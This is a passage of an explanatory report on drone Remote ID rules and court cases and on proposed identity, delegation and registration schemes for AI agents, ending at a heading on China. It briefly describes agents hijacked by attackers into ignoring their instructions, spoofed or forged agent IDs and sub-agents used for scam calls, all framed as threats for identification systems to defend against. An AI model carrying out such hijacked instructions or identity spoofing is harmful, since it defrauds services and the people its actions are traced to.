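On 19 May 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule for model aircraft in *Taylor v. Huerta*. According to Lawfare, the judges thought that its new requirements, fees and penalties made it a new rule, not an old one. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Congress could repeal its ban, but took no position on whether it should. By then the rule covered hundreds of thousands of hobbyists, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Federal Drone Registry Declared Unlawful*. Commercial drones still had to be registered.

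Congress reversed the result in less than seven months. A defence law of December 2017 declared that the rules "shall be restored to effect", according to the text reproduced on Rupprecht Law, the site of a lawyer who had worked on the challenge. In 2018 Congress also replaced section 336 and expressly allowed the FAA to require registration and remote identification of hobby drones. Taylor had won because the FAA lacked a power that Congress could grant. The motorists of the 1900s, who lost, had mostly argued that number plates violated their rights.

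### How Remote ID works

A bystander can't read a number written on a drone that is 300 feet up. The FAA therefore proposed at the end of 2019 that drones should transmit an identity, and it published the final rule, FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), on 15 January 2021. The agency calls the signal a "digital license plate", although it carries much more than a plate does. An owner can buy a drone with the transmitter built in, which the rule calls standard Remote ID, or attach a separate broadcast module to an older drone. The FAA's guidance lists what each must send:

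| | Built-in Remote ID | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The drone's serial number, or a session ID | The module's own serial number |
| Drone's position, height and speed | Yes | Yes |
| Where the person is | Position of the controller | Position where the drone took off |
| Emergency status | Yes | No |
| Time | Yes | Yes |

The most detailed account of how the system performs is *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), by ASSURE, a group of universities that studies drones for the FAA. According to the report, a drone must send a message at least once a second and give its own position to within 100 feet. Some models send as many as 16 a second, but analysts discard most of the extra data. The signal normally travels by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires an openly published format and frequencies that personal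 devices can receive without a licence, so a phone with a suitable app can pick up the signal. The company that supplied ASSURE's receivers estimated their range at about three nautical miles in towns and seven in the countryside.

The FAA originally wanted drones to report over the internet as well, to companies that would make the information available online. It dropped the plan after public opposition and technical difficulties. A local broadcast is cheaper, works without mobile coverage and does not depend on a central service that might fail. Its main disadvantage is that a flight goes unrecorded unless a receiver is within range.

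The FAA also decided against ADS-B for drones. An advisory committee had feared that drones' signals would drown out those from aircraft with people aboard. ASSURE later judged this unlikely except around the busiest airports, because it never detected more than nine drones flying at once in its two busiest areas. But its receivers could not detect drones that were not transmitting, so the true number may have been higher.

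Some flights are exempt. People may fly drones without Remote ID at sites the FAA has approved at the request of a flying club, school or university, as long as the operator also stays within the site. A drone of 0.55 pounds or less needs Remote ID only if its owner uses it in a way that requires registration, such as for business, according to the FAA's *RemoteID Executive Summary* (2021).

### What a bystander can find out

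Anyone within range can read a drone's serial number and its pilot's location, but only the FAA can connect the number to a name. The agency requires owners to list the serial number of the drone or its broadcast module in their registration. Its register of drone owners, unlike its register of crewed aircraft, is closed to the public, but the FAA gives names to police and security agencies on request.

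The serial number is therefore a pseudonymous identifier. But it never changes, so somebody who records it can recognise the same drone on later flights, as trackers do with private jets. The rule addresses this with the session ID, which Crowell's *A Bright End to a Bleak Year* describes as a random code for each flight. It would protect owners better than the temporary address for aircraft, which changes far less often. But GAO's *Drones* (2024) described the session ID as an option that operators might have in the future. It would not be available with an add-on module.

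A session ID would not hide the pilot's position either, so an angry neighbour with a phone could still find the pilot without knowing their name.

### RaceDayQuads goes to court

In March 2021, Tyler Brennan, who owned RaceDayQuads, an Orlando shop that sells racing drones, asked the same Washington appeals court to overturn the rule. According to Bloomberg Law's *FAA Rule Requiring Remote ID of Drones Deemed Constitutional* (2022), he called Remote ID "constant, warrantless governmental surveillance" that violated the Fourth Amendment. The signal could let police follow pilots and find out who they were. His lawyers also argued that when a pilot flew from the land around a home, Remote ID amounted to a search of that land, which the Constitution protects almost as strongly as the house.

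The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge on 29 July 2022 in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson*. Judge Cornelia Pillard held that pilots generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of a drone and its controls during a flight. In a passage quoted by Mondaq, she doubted that anything "could be private about flying a drone" outdoors. She also rejected objections to how the FAA had made the rule.

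Brennan had challenged the rule on its face, more than a year before pilots had to comply, so the judges considered what it authorised and had no example of police using it to follow anyone. Pillard's answer is convincing when an officer happens to notice one flight, but less so when a police force keeps the signals from a network of receivers for months. That would raise the question that has divided judges over plate cameras, and the records would show where the pilot had stood as well as where the drone had been.

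The question became more pressing in June 2025, when an executive order required that police and other agencies get automated, near-real-time access to Remote ID records. Drone Industry Review (2025) reports that privacy groups then pushed for limits on how long agencies keep the information and for warrant requirements in some cases.

### Police had the number but could not look it up

The rule gave manufacturers until September 2022 to build in the transmitter and operators until 16 September 2023 to use one. Four days before the second deadline, the FAA announced that it might not act against operators who failed to comply before 16 March 2024. Shops did not have enough add-on modules, and the agency had not worked through the applications for exempt sites. Both problems affected owners of older or home-built drones, who could not comply just by switching on their drones.

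GAO reported in June 2024 that the local, state and tribal police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID. To find a drone's owner from its serial number, an officer had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also worked on drug smuggling. The agents usually replied within 48 hours, but a typical flight lasts less than 35 minutes, according to ASSURE. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO interviewed said they needed the owner's details in real time, and one large city force had expected to get direct access to them when the rule took effect.

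The FAA has since built DiSCVR, a system that lets authorised users look up registrations. In March 2026, more than five years after publishing the rule, the agency demonstrated a lookup application to state and local police at a conference. The Department of Homeland Security had expected to deploy its own application by August 2025, but GAO still lists its recommendation on that project as open. The Department of Justice chose not to join DiSCVR and has no direct access to the FAA's drone data.

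### How many drones comply?

Half of commercial registrations listed Remote ID equipment in April 2025, and fewer than a third of recreational ones did, according to figures the FAA gave ASSURE:

| April 2025 | Commercial | Recreational |
|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 415,095 | 456,169 |
| Listing Remote ID equipment | 207,665 (50%) | 139,166 (31%) |
| Of those, built in | 81% | 76% |
| Of those, add-on module | 19% | 24% |

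These percentages show what owners have entered in the register, which may differ from what their drones transmit. ASSURE thinks the entries are highly likely to be out of date, because its sensors mostly detect new drones with built-in equipment, and an owner can fly one without updating a registration. Other registered drones may no longer be flying. ASSURE's sensors usually detected a given drone in only one month.

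The register also leaves out owners who never signed up. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, says many hobbyists either don't know they must register or don't bother. FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 837,513 registrations in November 2025. Ten years earlier, the FAA predicted that hobbyists would buy 1.6 million drones in one year. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since one hobbyist's registration covers several drones and people throw old ones away.

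Pilots whose drones broadcast an identity still break other rules. The FAA publishes maps of the maximum heights at which it can readily approve drone flights near airports. In ASSURE's follow-up study, which used 166 sensors at 64 places, 58% of the flights in mapped areas went above those heights, though some of the pilots may have had special permission. The study didn't cover drones that weren't broadcasting, so it can't show whether an identifier makes pilots more careful. The Michigan judges who upheld Detroit's car numbers in 1905 expected "fear of discovery" to make drivers more careful, but until recently a drone pilot had little reason to think that a police officer could look up the drone's number.

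### Silence and false signals

Department of Justice officials told GAO that Remote ID could help them pick out a drone flown for a criminal purpose, because it would stand out among the registered ones. This works only if most law-abiding operators broadcast an identity. NHTSA had made the same argument for labelling the parts of more cars. Many older drones still do not broadcast, so an officer who sees a drone and receives no signal may be looking at one flown by a hobbyist who has not bought a broadcast module.

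A signal may also be false. The FAA doesn't require messages to carry a digital signature, so a receiver can't check that a message came from the drone it names, just as it can't check a ship's AIS message. Hobbyists have published code that makes a cheap radio board imitate drones that do not exist. An officer can look for a drone at the reported position, but an automatic network of receivers can't. Somebody could also broadcast the serial number of another person's drone and send the police to the wrong owner, as criminals in Britain do with cloned number plates.

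An add-on module can mislead even when its owner is honest. Its serial number identifies the module rather than the drone, and the owner may move the module from one drone to another. The signal then leads to the right person, but ASSURE points out that it does not show which drone was flying.

The European Union has a partial defence against copied numbers. Operators register and load their registration number into the drone, which broadcasts it. *UAS Remote Identification*, an online guide to the rules, quotes a requirement that add-on equipment also let the operator enter any additional number the register has supplied, check that the whole string is consistent, and report an error if it is not. A person who copies a number from a broadcast does not have the additional part, so entering the copied number in another drone should fail. The check does not stop someone who builds a transmitter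 without it.

### Manufacturers reach more drones than owners do

On 15 February 2024, one of ASSURE's sensors recorded a drone hitting the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis about 658 feet up and falling to the ground. The researchers identified it as a DJI Mini 3 from the serial number it broadcast. At about 249 grams, it was light enough that a hobbyist did not have to register it or use Remote ID, and the FAA was still being lenient with operators who did have to use it. The drone was transmitting anyway because DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, had built the equipment in.

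Drones in this lightest class made up 32% of those that ASSURE could sort by weight. About four-fifths of the Remote ID equipment on the register was built in rather than added as a module. This is because a manufacturer adds the transmitter to a model once, and every buyer gets it without doing anything. The owner of an older drone has to learn about the rule, find a module, buy it, attach it and update the register. Under the regulation, a standard drone must also be unable to take off unless its Remote ID is working.

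Having few manufacturers to supervise also helps. According to DroneXL, DJI made more than 96% of the drones in ASSURE's follow-up study, although estimates of its share of sales run from 76% to 90%. The study probably overstates DJI's dominance because its sensors detect only drones that broadcast, and smaller manufacturers have been slower to comply. SkySafe, a drone-tracking company, examined seven brands in early 2024. ASDNews (2024) reports that SkySafe found "Minor Issues" at DJI and "Major Flaws" at Autel, and rated SwellPro, EXO and Yuneec "Not Compliant". One EXO drone that was supposed to have built-in Remote ID transmitted nothing. SkySafe sells related services, so it has an interest in finding faults, but others can easily check whether a drone is transmitting.

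American policy on foreign drones may make drones harder to identify. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve most radio equipment before it can be sold in the United States, stopped approving new foreign-made drones on security grounds. If this pushes buyers towards smaller brands or home-built machines, fewer new drones may broadcast an identity. Like a self-hosted AI agent, a drone that its owner assembles from parts has no manufacturer who can be required to build in identification.

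The FAA also wants drones that fly beyond their pilots' sight to share their positions over a network, which would require more from manufacturers than a local broadcast. It proposed rules for such flights in August 2025 and reopened them for comment in February 2026. In May it told GAO that it had not yet issued the final rules.

The duty on manufacturers leaves one large gap. They can install a unique number and a transmitter, but they don't know who will fly the drone, so the name has to come from the owner. In April 2025, half of commercial registrants and more than two-thirds of recreational ones had not completed that step. If the Indianapolis pilot was a hobbyist who had never registered, the FAA would have had a valid serial number but no name, and investigators would have had to ask DJI which shop sold the drone, then ask the shop who bought it.

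## 2024 to 2026: designs for AI agent IDs

In 2024, Chan and colleagues published the first detailed design for agent IDs, built around companies that run AI agents for their users. Unlike a drone manufacturer, such a company can usually tell who is using its agent, because it starts each session and has the user's account details.

### An ID for every instance

In Chan and colleagues' design, an ID contains an identifier for one instance and attributes, which are any information that somebody dealing with the instance might want. The identifier could be as simple as a code for the system followed by a code for the instance, so the identifiers for all sessions of the same assistant would start with the same characters. For attributes, they suggest that deployers start by including a system card (a developer's published description of a system and its tests), a database of incidents involving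 the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

Links between parent and child instances would help police trace some scams to the user behind them. For example, a user might tell an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps at different companies, and each asks a telephone service for a line. The service records each sub-agent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers, who follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The police could instead trace the sub-agents' internet addresses, so the IDs might only save them time.

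The case for IDs is stronger when an agent malfunctions and spams several websites. Each site can cancel the access code it issued, but the agent can still move on to the next site. If the agent shows every site the same ID, they can all report it to the deployer, who can shut it down.

A deployer also has to decide when an instance has changed enough to need a new ID. Chan and colleagues work through the main cases:

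| What the user does | What happens to the ID |
|---|---|
| Starts a new chat | The deployer issues a new ID |
| Reopens a saved chat | The chat keeps its ID |
| Asks for a different answer and continues from both versions | Each branch gets its own ID, linked to the original |
| Combines several instances into one system | The combined system gets a new ID, linked to its parts |
| Trains the model further on their own data | The code for the system changes and links to the old one |

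British shipowners who altered a hull in the 1780s faced a similar rule, but software users can avoid it more easily. If a user copies the text of an old chat into a new one, the new instance behaves much like the old one but has no link to it. The deployer could look for such copies by comparing a user's conversations, but Chan and colleagues would consider doing this only where the stakes are high.

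### Three attacks

Suppose a hotel receives a booking request with an ID attached. Chan and colleagues describe three ways in which an attacker could mislead the hotel:

- Tampering: the attacker changes a genuine ID on its way to the hotel.
- ID spoofing: the attacker makes up an ID and pretends that a well-known deployer issued it.
- Instance spoofing: the attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different instance.

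The last two resemble the invented numbers of early Chicago motorists and the cloned plates of modern Britain.

Existing technology can defend against each attack. The encryption that protects ordinary web traffic prevents tampering. A deployer's digital signature stops others from forging an ID in its name. The deployer can also bind an ID to the particular messages an instance produces, which stops someone from moving it to another instance. C2PA, a standard for recording where images and other content came from, already does something similar.

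None of this makes the attributes accurate, since a deployer may sign an ID that links to an out-of-date system card. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's original card. The hotel also has to decide whether to trust the deployer, a question Chan and colleagues set aside.

Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move large sums of money or contact people. A service could limit how many requests it accepts from agents without IDs, but should still admit them, partly because people who host their own agents would otherwise have to use a deployer or lose access. Chan and colleagues hope somebody will build these people a free, automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that browsers use to check websites.

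A limit on requests is a sensible first step because it would hardly affect somebody whose self-hosted agent books one train ticket a month, but it would hinder a spammer who needs to send 10,000 messages an hour. Secure web connections spread in much the same way. No central authority enforced them, but browsers began to warn users about sites that lacked them.

### Identity binding and delegation

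In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) placed IDs within a wider set of shared systems that operate outside the agents. They compared training a safe agent to driver training, and the shared systems to traffic lights and speed cameras. Hadfield, a co-author, later helped write the August 2026 proposal for pseudonymous identifiers.

The paper separates an agent's ID from identity binding, which means checking who a person or company is and then linking them to an agent or its actions. It compares identity binding to licence plates. A trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them when necessary, as internet providers give customers' details to criminal investigators. More than one party may have to answer for an agent. If an employee uses one at work, the manager who reviews its actions and the company itself may share responsibility.

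The paper points out that an ID is useful only if other people's systems recognise it. A tool that lets a user stop or undo an agent's actions works even if nobody else has adopted it, so a firm with little money might reasonably start with such a tool. The paper also mentions TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. Research cited in the paper found that sites TrustARC certified were less trustworthy than uncertified sites. A private register of agents could fail in the same way if its income came from the people it registered.

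Knowing whose agent has arrived doesn't tell a hotel whether that person agreed to the booking. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) address this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* by extending two standards that many websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets people give one service limited access to another, such as letting a calendar read an airline itinerary. OpenID Connect adds a login, so a user can sign in to one site with an account from another company, such as Google, that acts as the identity provider.

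Under their scheme, an agent's authority rests on three tokens, which are small signed files:

- The user's ID token comes from the identity provider and identifies the person.
- The agent's ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, contains references to the other two. It sets out what the agent may do and when the permission ends, or where to check whether the user has withdrawn it.

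In one of their examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's own credentials. The agent can read text but not video, so it misses a specialist's recorded assessment, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the portal had received a description of the agent's limits, it could have asked for a human to review the recording.

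South and colleagues don't think written instructions reliably limit an agent, since an attacker may trick the agent into ignoring them. They suggest having an AI model translate the user's words into formal rules for the user to approve. If the user says the agent may use a project's files but not the financial folders, the computer system blocks those folders, so the agent can't open them even if an attacker has hijacked it.

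Signed permission would also help settle legal disputes. Under the law of agency, a business can be bound by its agent's actions if a reasonable outsider would have thought the agent had authority. A delegation token lets the outsider check whether it did. However, a token would not let a company avoid responsibility for its own software. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer.

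### One check from start to finish

The designs differ in detail, but most use some part of the following sequence. Suppose Mary Jones wants her agent to book hotel rooms.

1. The agent's software creates two matching keys. The secret key stays with the agent, and the public key goes to the register. Jones proves who she is to the register, which records her name and issues a credential. This is a short file with an identifier, the agent's public key and an expiry date. The register signs it with its own secret key.
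2. The agent writes a booking request, adds the hotel's address and the time, signs it all with its secret key and sends it with the credential.
3. The hotel's computer uses the register's public key to check that the register issued the credential. It then uses the public key inside the credential to check that the agent signed this request.
4. The computer asks the register whether it has revoked the credential, or consults a recent list. The signatures can't show this, because a credential that Jones reported stolen an hour ago still has a valid signature.
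5. The hotel accepts the booking, refuses it or asks for more information.
6. A month later, the hotel discovers that the agent booked 50 rooms under false names and never paid. It sends the register the identifier, the signed request and its reason for asking. The register looks up Jones and gives the hotel her name if its rules or a court allow it.

The signatures protect against all three attacks. If somebody changes the request in transit, the agent's signature no longer matches. A forged credential lacks the register's signature. Another agent can copy the credential, which isn't secret, but can't sign a new request without the original agent's secret key. Ships' AIS messages and drones' Remote ID signals don't have this protection.

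The signed request is also good evidence, because the hotel could not have forged it without the agent's key. Jones could still argue that somebody had stolen the key, just as a British motorist can argue that somebody has cloned a plate. If a thief copies the agent and its secret key, the hotel can't tell the copy from the original until Jones notices and reports the theft to the register.

The sequence also depends on Jones giving the register a true name. If the register accepts a false one, as the Federal Aviation Administration once accepted "John Doe" as an aircraft owner, the hotel will verify both signatures correctly but identify the wrong person.

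### A different name for every service

If the agent gave every hotel, shop and clinic the same identifier, those services could pool their records and follow Jones around the internet, much as police follow a car through plate cameras. Hadfield and colleagues therefore propose pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, each used by only one pair, such as Jones and the hotel. The design came out of a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and other organisations on 8 and 9 August 2026.

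Their article does not explain how to generate the identifiers, but OpenID Connect has a method for human logins that uses a hash, a calculation that turns any text into a string of fixed length. A hash is quick to calculate but, in practice, impossible to reverse, and a tiny change in the text changes the whole result. With SHA-256, a common method, the character 1 gives a hash beginning 6b86b273 and the character 2 gives one beginning d4735e3a.

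The provider joins the service's domain name, the user's account number and a long secret value called a salt, and hashes the result:

identifier = SHA-256(service's domain + account number + salt)

Suppose that Jones has account number 4471 at the register. The identifiers in this example are invented and shortened:

| Who receives it | What the register hashes | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel, in May | hotel.example + 4471 + salt | 5f0c27… |
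| Hotel, in June | hotel.example + 4471 + salt | 5f0c27… |
| Shop, in June | shop.example + 4471 + salt | c81ab4… |

The hotel receives the same identifier each time, so it can recognise a returning customer or block one who didn't pay. The shop receives a different one. If the two compare their lists, they can't tell that 5f0c27 and c81ab4 are the same person. The register can link them, because it holds the salt and can repeat the calculation for any account.

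The salt has to be secret. Otherwise, the hotel could hash its domain name with every account number from 1 to 10 million until one result matched 5f0c27, which would take a computer seconds. The shop could do the same, and both would find account number 4471.

Services could link Jones's dealings even without a shared identifier. Two services that saw the same public key would know they were dealing with the same agent, so her agent would also need a separate pair of keys for each service. The hotel and shop may both have her name, email address or card number anyway, so the method protects her best when she uses an agent to read, search or post without giving those details.

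It also doesn't hide her from the register. South and colleagues warn that identity providers could record which services an agent visits and build a profile of its user. They list pairwise identifiers as one remedy, but these only prevent the services from linking their records of the same user. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party hold the sensitive records in escrow and release them only through a legal process if the agent has caused harm.

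A pairwise identifier shows that a responsible person exists, but little else. Hadfield and colleagues propose adding an agent profile, also held by a third party, with the name of the principal and the scope of what the agent may do. The profile would also list the models the agent runs on, the tests they have been through and the company that provides the agent. Each service would choose how much to ask for. A news site might ignore identity, a shop might confirm that the identifier exists, and a bank might require proof of authority and the principal's name before a large transfer. Hadfield and colleagues believe industry could start on this with existing technical standards and without a new law, but governments began to set up their own schemes in 2026.

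### Signed requests on the web

The design that companies have begun to use, Web Bot Auth, is simpler and identifies much less. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group for it covers search crawlers, web archivers, link checkers and agents that visit websites for a user. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the group's main draft, describes how a bot signs its requests. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

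Websites now recognise bots mainly by the name they give, which anyone can copy, or by their internet address. Addresses are confusing because a bot's owner often rents computers from a cloud company, which owns the addresses and may have rented them to somebody else before. Under the draft, a signed request therefore has three extra lines:

| Line | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The web address where the bot's operator publishes its public keys |
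| Signature-Input | Which parts of the request the signature covers, when it begins and ends, and which key made it |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The website fetches the public keys from the address in the first line and checks the signature. It can keep the keys for later visits. In the draft's example, the signature is valid for 11,111 seconds, or just over three hours. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours.

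In this system the identifier is the web address, so an operator can change keys without losing its reputation. A website that trusts signer.example can let its bots in, limit how often they visit, or block them all.

The protection is weaker than in the full sequence with a register. If a signature covers only the website's name, anyone who intercepts it can use it for other requests to the same site until it expires. An operator can prevent this by signing more of the request, but the draft does not require it. The draft also has no revocation mechanism. If somebody steals a key, the operator can remove it from the published list, but a website that has saved the list may accept the stolen key until it refreshes its copy.

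A valid signature shows only that somebody with a key from that address signed the request. Meunier and Major write that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon the address and start another. Meunier and Major accept these limits because they designed the system for honest bots that want websites to recognise them.

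The group's charter, on IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, excludes authenticating the person using an agent, tracking bots' reputations, and detecting bots that don't take part. Meunier and Major also advise operators against tying a key to one person, since websites could then use it to track that person.

The formal standard is behind schedule. The IETF approved the working group's charter on 23 October 2025 and expected the group to send its main specifications for approval by the end of April 2026. The first version the group adopted is dated 1 September 2026 and is still a draft.

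### Who signs already

Companies began signing requests before the standard was finished. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT agent, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service signs requests by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check the signatures for the websites they serve. CHEQ reports that Google began signing requests from some of its bots and crawlers in June 2026. It also says that Shopify, which hosts online shops, announced in May that its signed bots would qualify for higher request limits. Lumar and CHEQ both sell services to website owners. Lumar still calls signing niche on the open web.

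Bots that sign their requests get better access in return, as New York's early motorists did for registering. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a category of "signed agents", which are directed mainly by end users. For an agent to qualify, the service that runs it or its browser must sign the requests and follow Cloudflare's policy.

Such a signature usually identifies the company that provides the software, not the user. Amazon's AgentCore Browser began with one key for the whole service, and according to Cloudflare, Amazon plans to switch to a separate key for each customer when the system is more mature. A key for the whole service is like the early Massachusetts dealer plates, which several cars shared. If Jones's agent signed with its provider's key, a hotel trying to find her would have to ask the provider and rely on its records and willingness to help.

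Visa and Mastercard have related projects, called Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay. Akamai mentions both, and says it is working with OpenAI and Amazon on signed requests. The payment projects could eventually have more influence than the web standard, since a shop doesn't need signatures from visitors who are only browsing but does need to know that a payment is valid.

### Draft registers

Engineers have also proposed registers of agents, and several have posted their proposals on the IETF's website, which can make them look more official than they are. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and it lasts at most six months unless the author renews it. The IETF labels drafts from individuals with a notice that they have "no formal standing" in its standards process. Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2026) carried this notice but has since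 become a working-group document. The three proposals below were all individual drafts in their 2026 versions.

*Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) is the most modest design. A bot's operator publishes a card with its identity, purpose, expected request rate and public keys. Cloudflare's example is a bot that collects cat pictures at an average of ten requests a second. Lists of these cards would help websites find operators' keys. Because operators describe themselves, a list of cards is more like a telephone directory than a vehicle register.

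Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposes a single worldwide register in which competing companies, called registrars, enrol agents, much as companies sell domain names. Each agent would get a permanent identifier that nobody could reuse. It would consist of "id" and 20 random letters, all consonants so that they can't spell a word somebody might want to buy. There are about 3.8 × 10²⁵ possible combinations.

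Drake's most interesting idea is to make it expensive to create many identities. At the two highest levels of assurance, each identity is tied to its own security chip in a computer or its own physical security token, so someone who wanted a thousand identities would need a thousand devices. This restores some of the scarcity that made a ship's hull a better identifier than the company that owned it. The lower levels allow identities backed by a cloud service or by software alone, but label them as such.

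However, the register would not lead a victim to an agent's principal. Drake forbids including the operator's contact details in an agent's record, although registrars may keep them separately. Human operators are optional, and no administrator can revoke an identity. A hotel could confirm that an agent was the same one it dealt with last year, but might not find anyone to bill. Ships have one IMO number for the hull and another for the owner, but Drake's register has an equivalent of only the hull number.

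*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) is part of a new protocol for agents' traffic, in which every request includes one number for the agent and another for its owner. The owner's number must lead to a document with the legal identity of a person or organisation. Software that follows the protocol must refuse an agent whose own number leads nowhere. An agent with a valid number but no traceable owner is classed as "experimental", whatever other evidence there is in its favour.

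The agent also keeps a chain of records, one for each action. Each record includes a hash of the one before, so deleting or altering a record breaks the chain. This would help an investigator reconstruct what happened over several months. But an agent gets a new number when its owner changes, as a British ship once did when it moved to a foreign flag, so a buyer could leave the agent's bad reputation behind. Every service also sees the same number for the owner, so two services could easily link a principal's dealings. Pairwise identifiers are meant to prevent this. Hood's draft, dated 1 June 2026, was due to expire on 3 December unless Hood renewed it.

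### The designs compared

| Design | What is identified | Who issues the identifier | Who can trace the principal | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (2024) | One instance | The deployer | The deployer, from its account records | Any service, though the authors advise limits instead of a ban |
| South and colleagues | A user, an agent and the agent's permissions | An identity provider; the user signs the permission | The identity provider, and services that receive the user's details | Any service that checks the tokens |
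| Hadfield and colleagues | An agent's principal, under a different name for each service | A third-party register | The register, on request or after a legal process | Any service, which decides how much to check |
| Meunier and Major | The web address where a bot's keys are published | The bot's operator | The operator, if it keeps records | Any website |
| Drake | A lasting identity tied to a device or key | One worldwide register, through registrars | Nobody from the register alone | Any service, but nobody can cancel the identity |
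| Hood | An agent and its owner | The platform that sets up the agent | Anyone who can look up the owner's number | Any system that follows the protocol |

Only signed web requests are used widely enough to show how far it is practical to refuse visitors without ID. Most web requests are unsigned because ordinary browsers do not sign them, and Meunier and Major write that a website can infer nothing about a visitor from a missing signature. A website that refused every unsigned request today would turn away nearly all its human customers. A service built only for agents could refuse them all without this problem.

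## 2026: governments begin to register agents

Between 16 and 29 June 2026, Estonia's prime minister, a Chinese regulator and a US senator each put forward a plan for identifying AI agents. Estonia wants to link a code for an agent to the person it works for. China has published a technical standard that includes identity codes for agents. The American bill would instead register the companies and people who provide agents.

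### Estonia promises an ID code

Estonians already file taxes, sign contracts and log in to their banks with a digital identity. It consists of a personal identification code, which isn't secret, and secret keys that the owner unlocks with a PIN, using an ID card or a phone. To have an agent prepare a tax declaration, a person has to log in and give the agent access to everything in the account.

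On 16 June, Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved a proposal from his AI advisory board to create a separate identity for agents. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) gives the government's examples of the limits an owner should be able to set. An agent might be allowed only to view data or prepare a document, or it might be allowed to draw up payments or act within a financial limit. Michal said it must be clear who is acting for whom, "with what rights", and who is ultimately responsible. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* says the plan covered agents working for people, companies and other organisations.

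This was closer to the signed permissions that South and colleagues designed than to a number plate, which doesn't show what the driver may do. Such limits work only if the service the agent is using can read them. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a separate project in which officials are working out how a public service should verify an agent's authority, allow only the right actions and record who was responsible.

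### The plan shrinks to one agent each

Estonia's minister of economic affairs and industry, Liina Vahtras, sent a draft law on AI agents to other ministries and agencies in October and gave them 12 days to respond. Practitioners, state agencies and lawyers criticised the draft, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) in the Russian-language Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости.

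The draft was much narrower than the June plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the government had first planned to let both individuals and companies register agents, with several allowed per person. Under the draft, only individuals could register agents, one each, and the government would see how that worked before going further. The code would be kept in a shared register, where the authorities could check whom an agent was acting for.

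Starting small limits the damage if something goes wrong, but it leaves out companies, which CPO Magazine notes are far ahead of individuals in using agents. A single code also gives little detail, like the one number that American hobbyists put on all their drones. If an Estonian ran two copies of the registered agent, a bank could see whose agent had made a payment but might not be able to tell from the code which copy had made it.

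### Cybernetica's objection

Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments. It called the draft incomplete and contradictory, said it could be dangerous if adopted as written, and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry had approved it by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that did.

Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, told the broadcaster ERR that registering an agent would not make it secure. The agent would also need a strong way to prove its identity and sign, comparable to an ID card. Otherwise, anyone who knew the code might be able to use it, since a code is only a string of characters.

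Ansper also warned that the scheme could make people less safe than they are now. If a woman protects her bank account with an ID card but authorises an agent with a weaker login to make payments from it, a thief can break into the agent instead of defeating the card. The risk grows with the power she gives the agent, so the spending limits that Michal described in June would help, but only if the bank enforced them.

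Vahtras replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, not give agents identities of their own. This is a retreat from June, when Michal promised "official digital identities for AI agents". It simplifies the legal position, because the person remains the only party with an identity. But it doesn't answer Ansper. If the code is easy to copy, a thief can pass off a payment as the work of the owner's agent, and an owner who regrets a purchase can blame the agent for it.

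The code could show that an agent had acted, but because registration is optional, actions without a code could also come from agents. A person could still log in with an ID card and let an unregistered agent take over the browser, and the service would record the agent's actions as the person's own.

Vahtras defended regulation with the example of an agent that searches for cheap flights, chooses a seat and pays with its user's credit card. Estonian law can require the country's public services to read the code, but a foreign airline has no obvious reason to look it up in an Estonian register. The scheme therefore seems likely to help least in the minister's example.

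The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. It would amend the Public Information Act, which also governs the state's databases, according to Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026). According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the code is meant to show whether a person or an agent took an action, and to ensure that agents' actions are safe, controllable and linked to a particular person. Supporters called the plan bold and critics called it a publicity stunt. The code could link actions to people if services adopted it, but safety depends on the kind of protections that Ansper asked for. Nobody can register an agent until the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, passes the bill.

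### China writes identity into a technical standard

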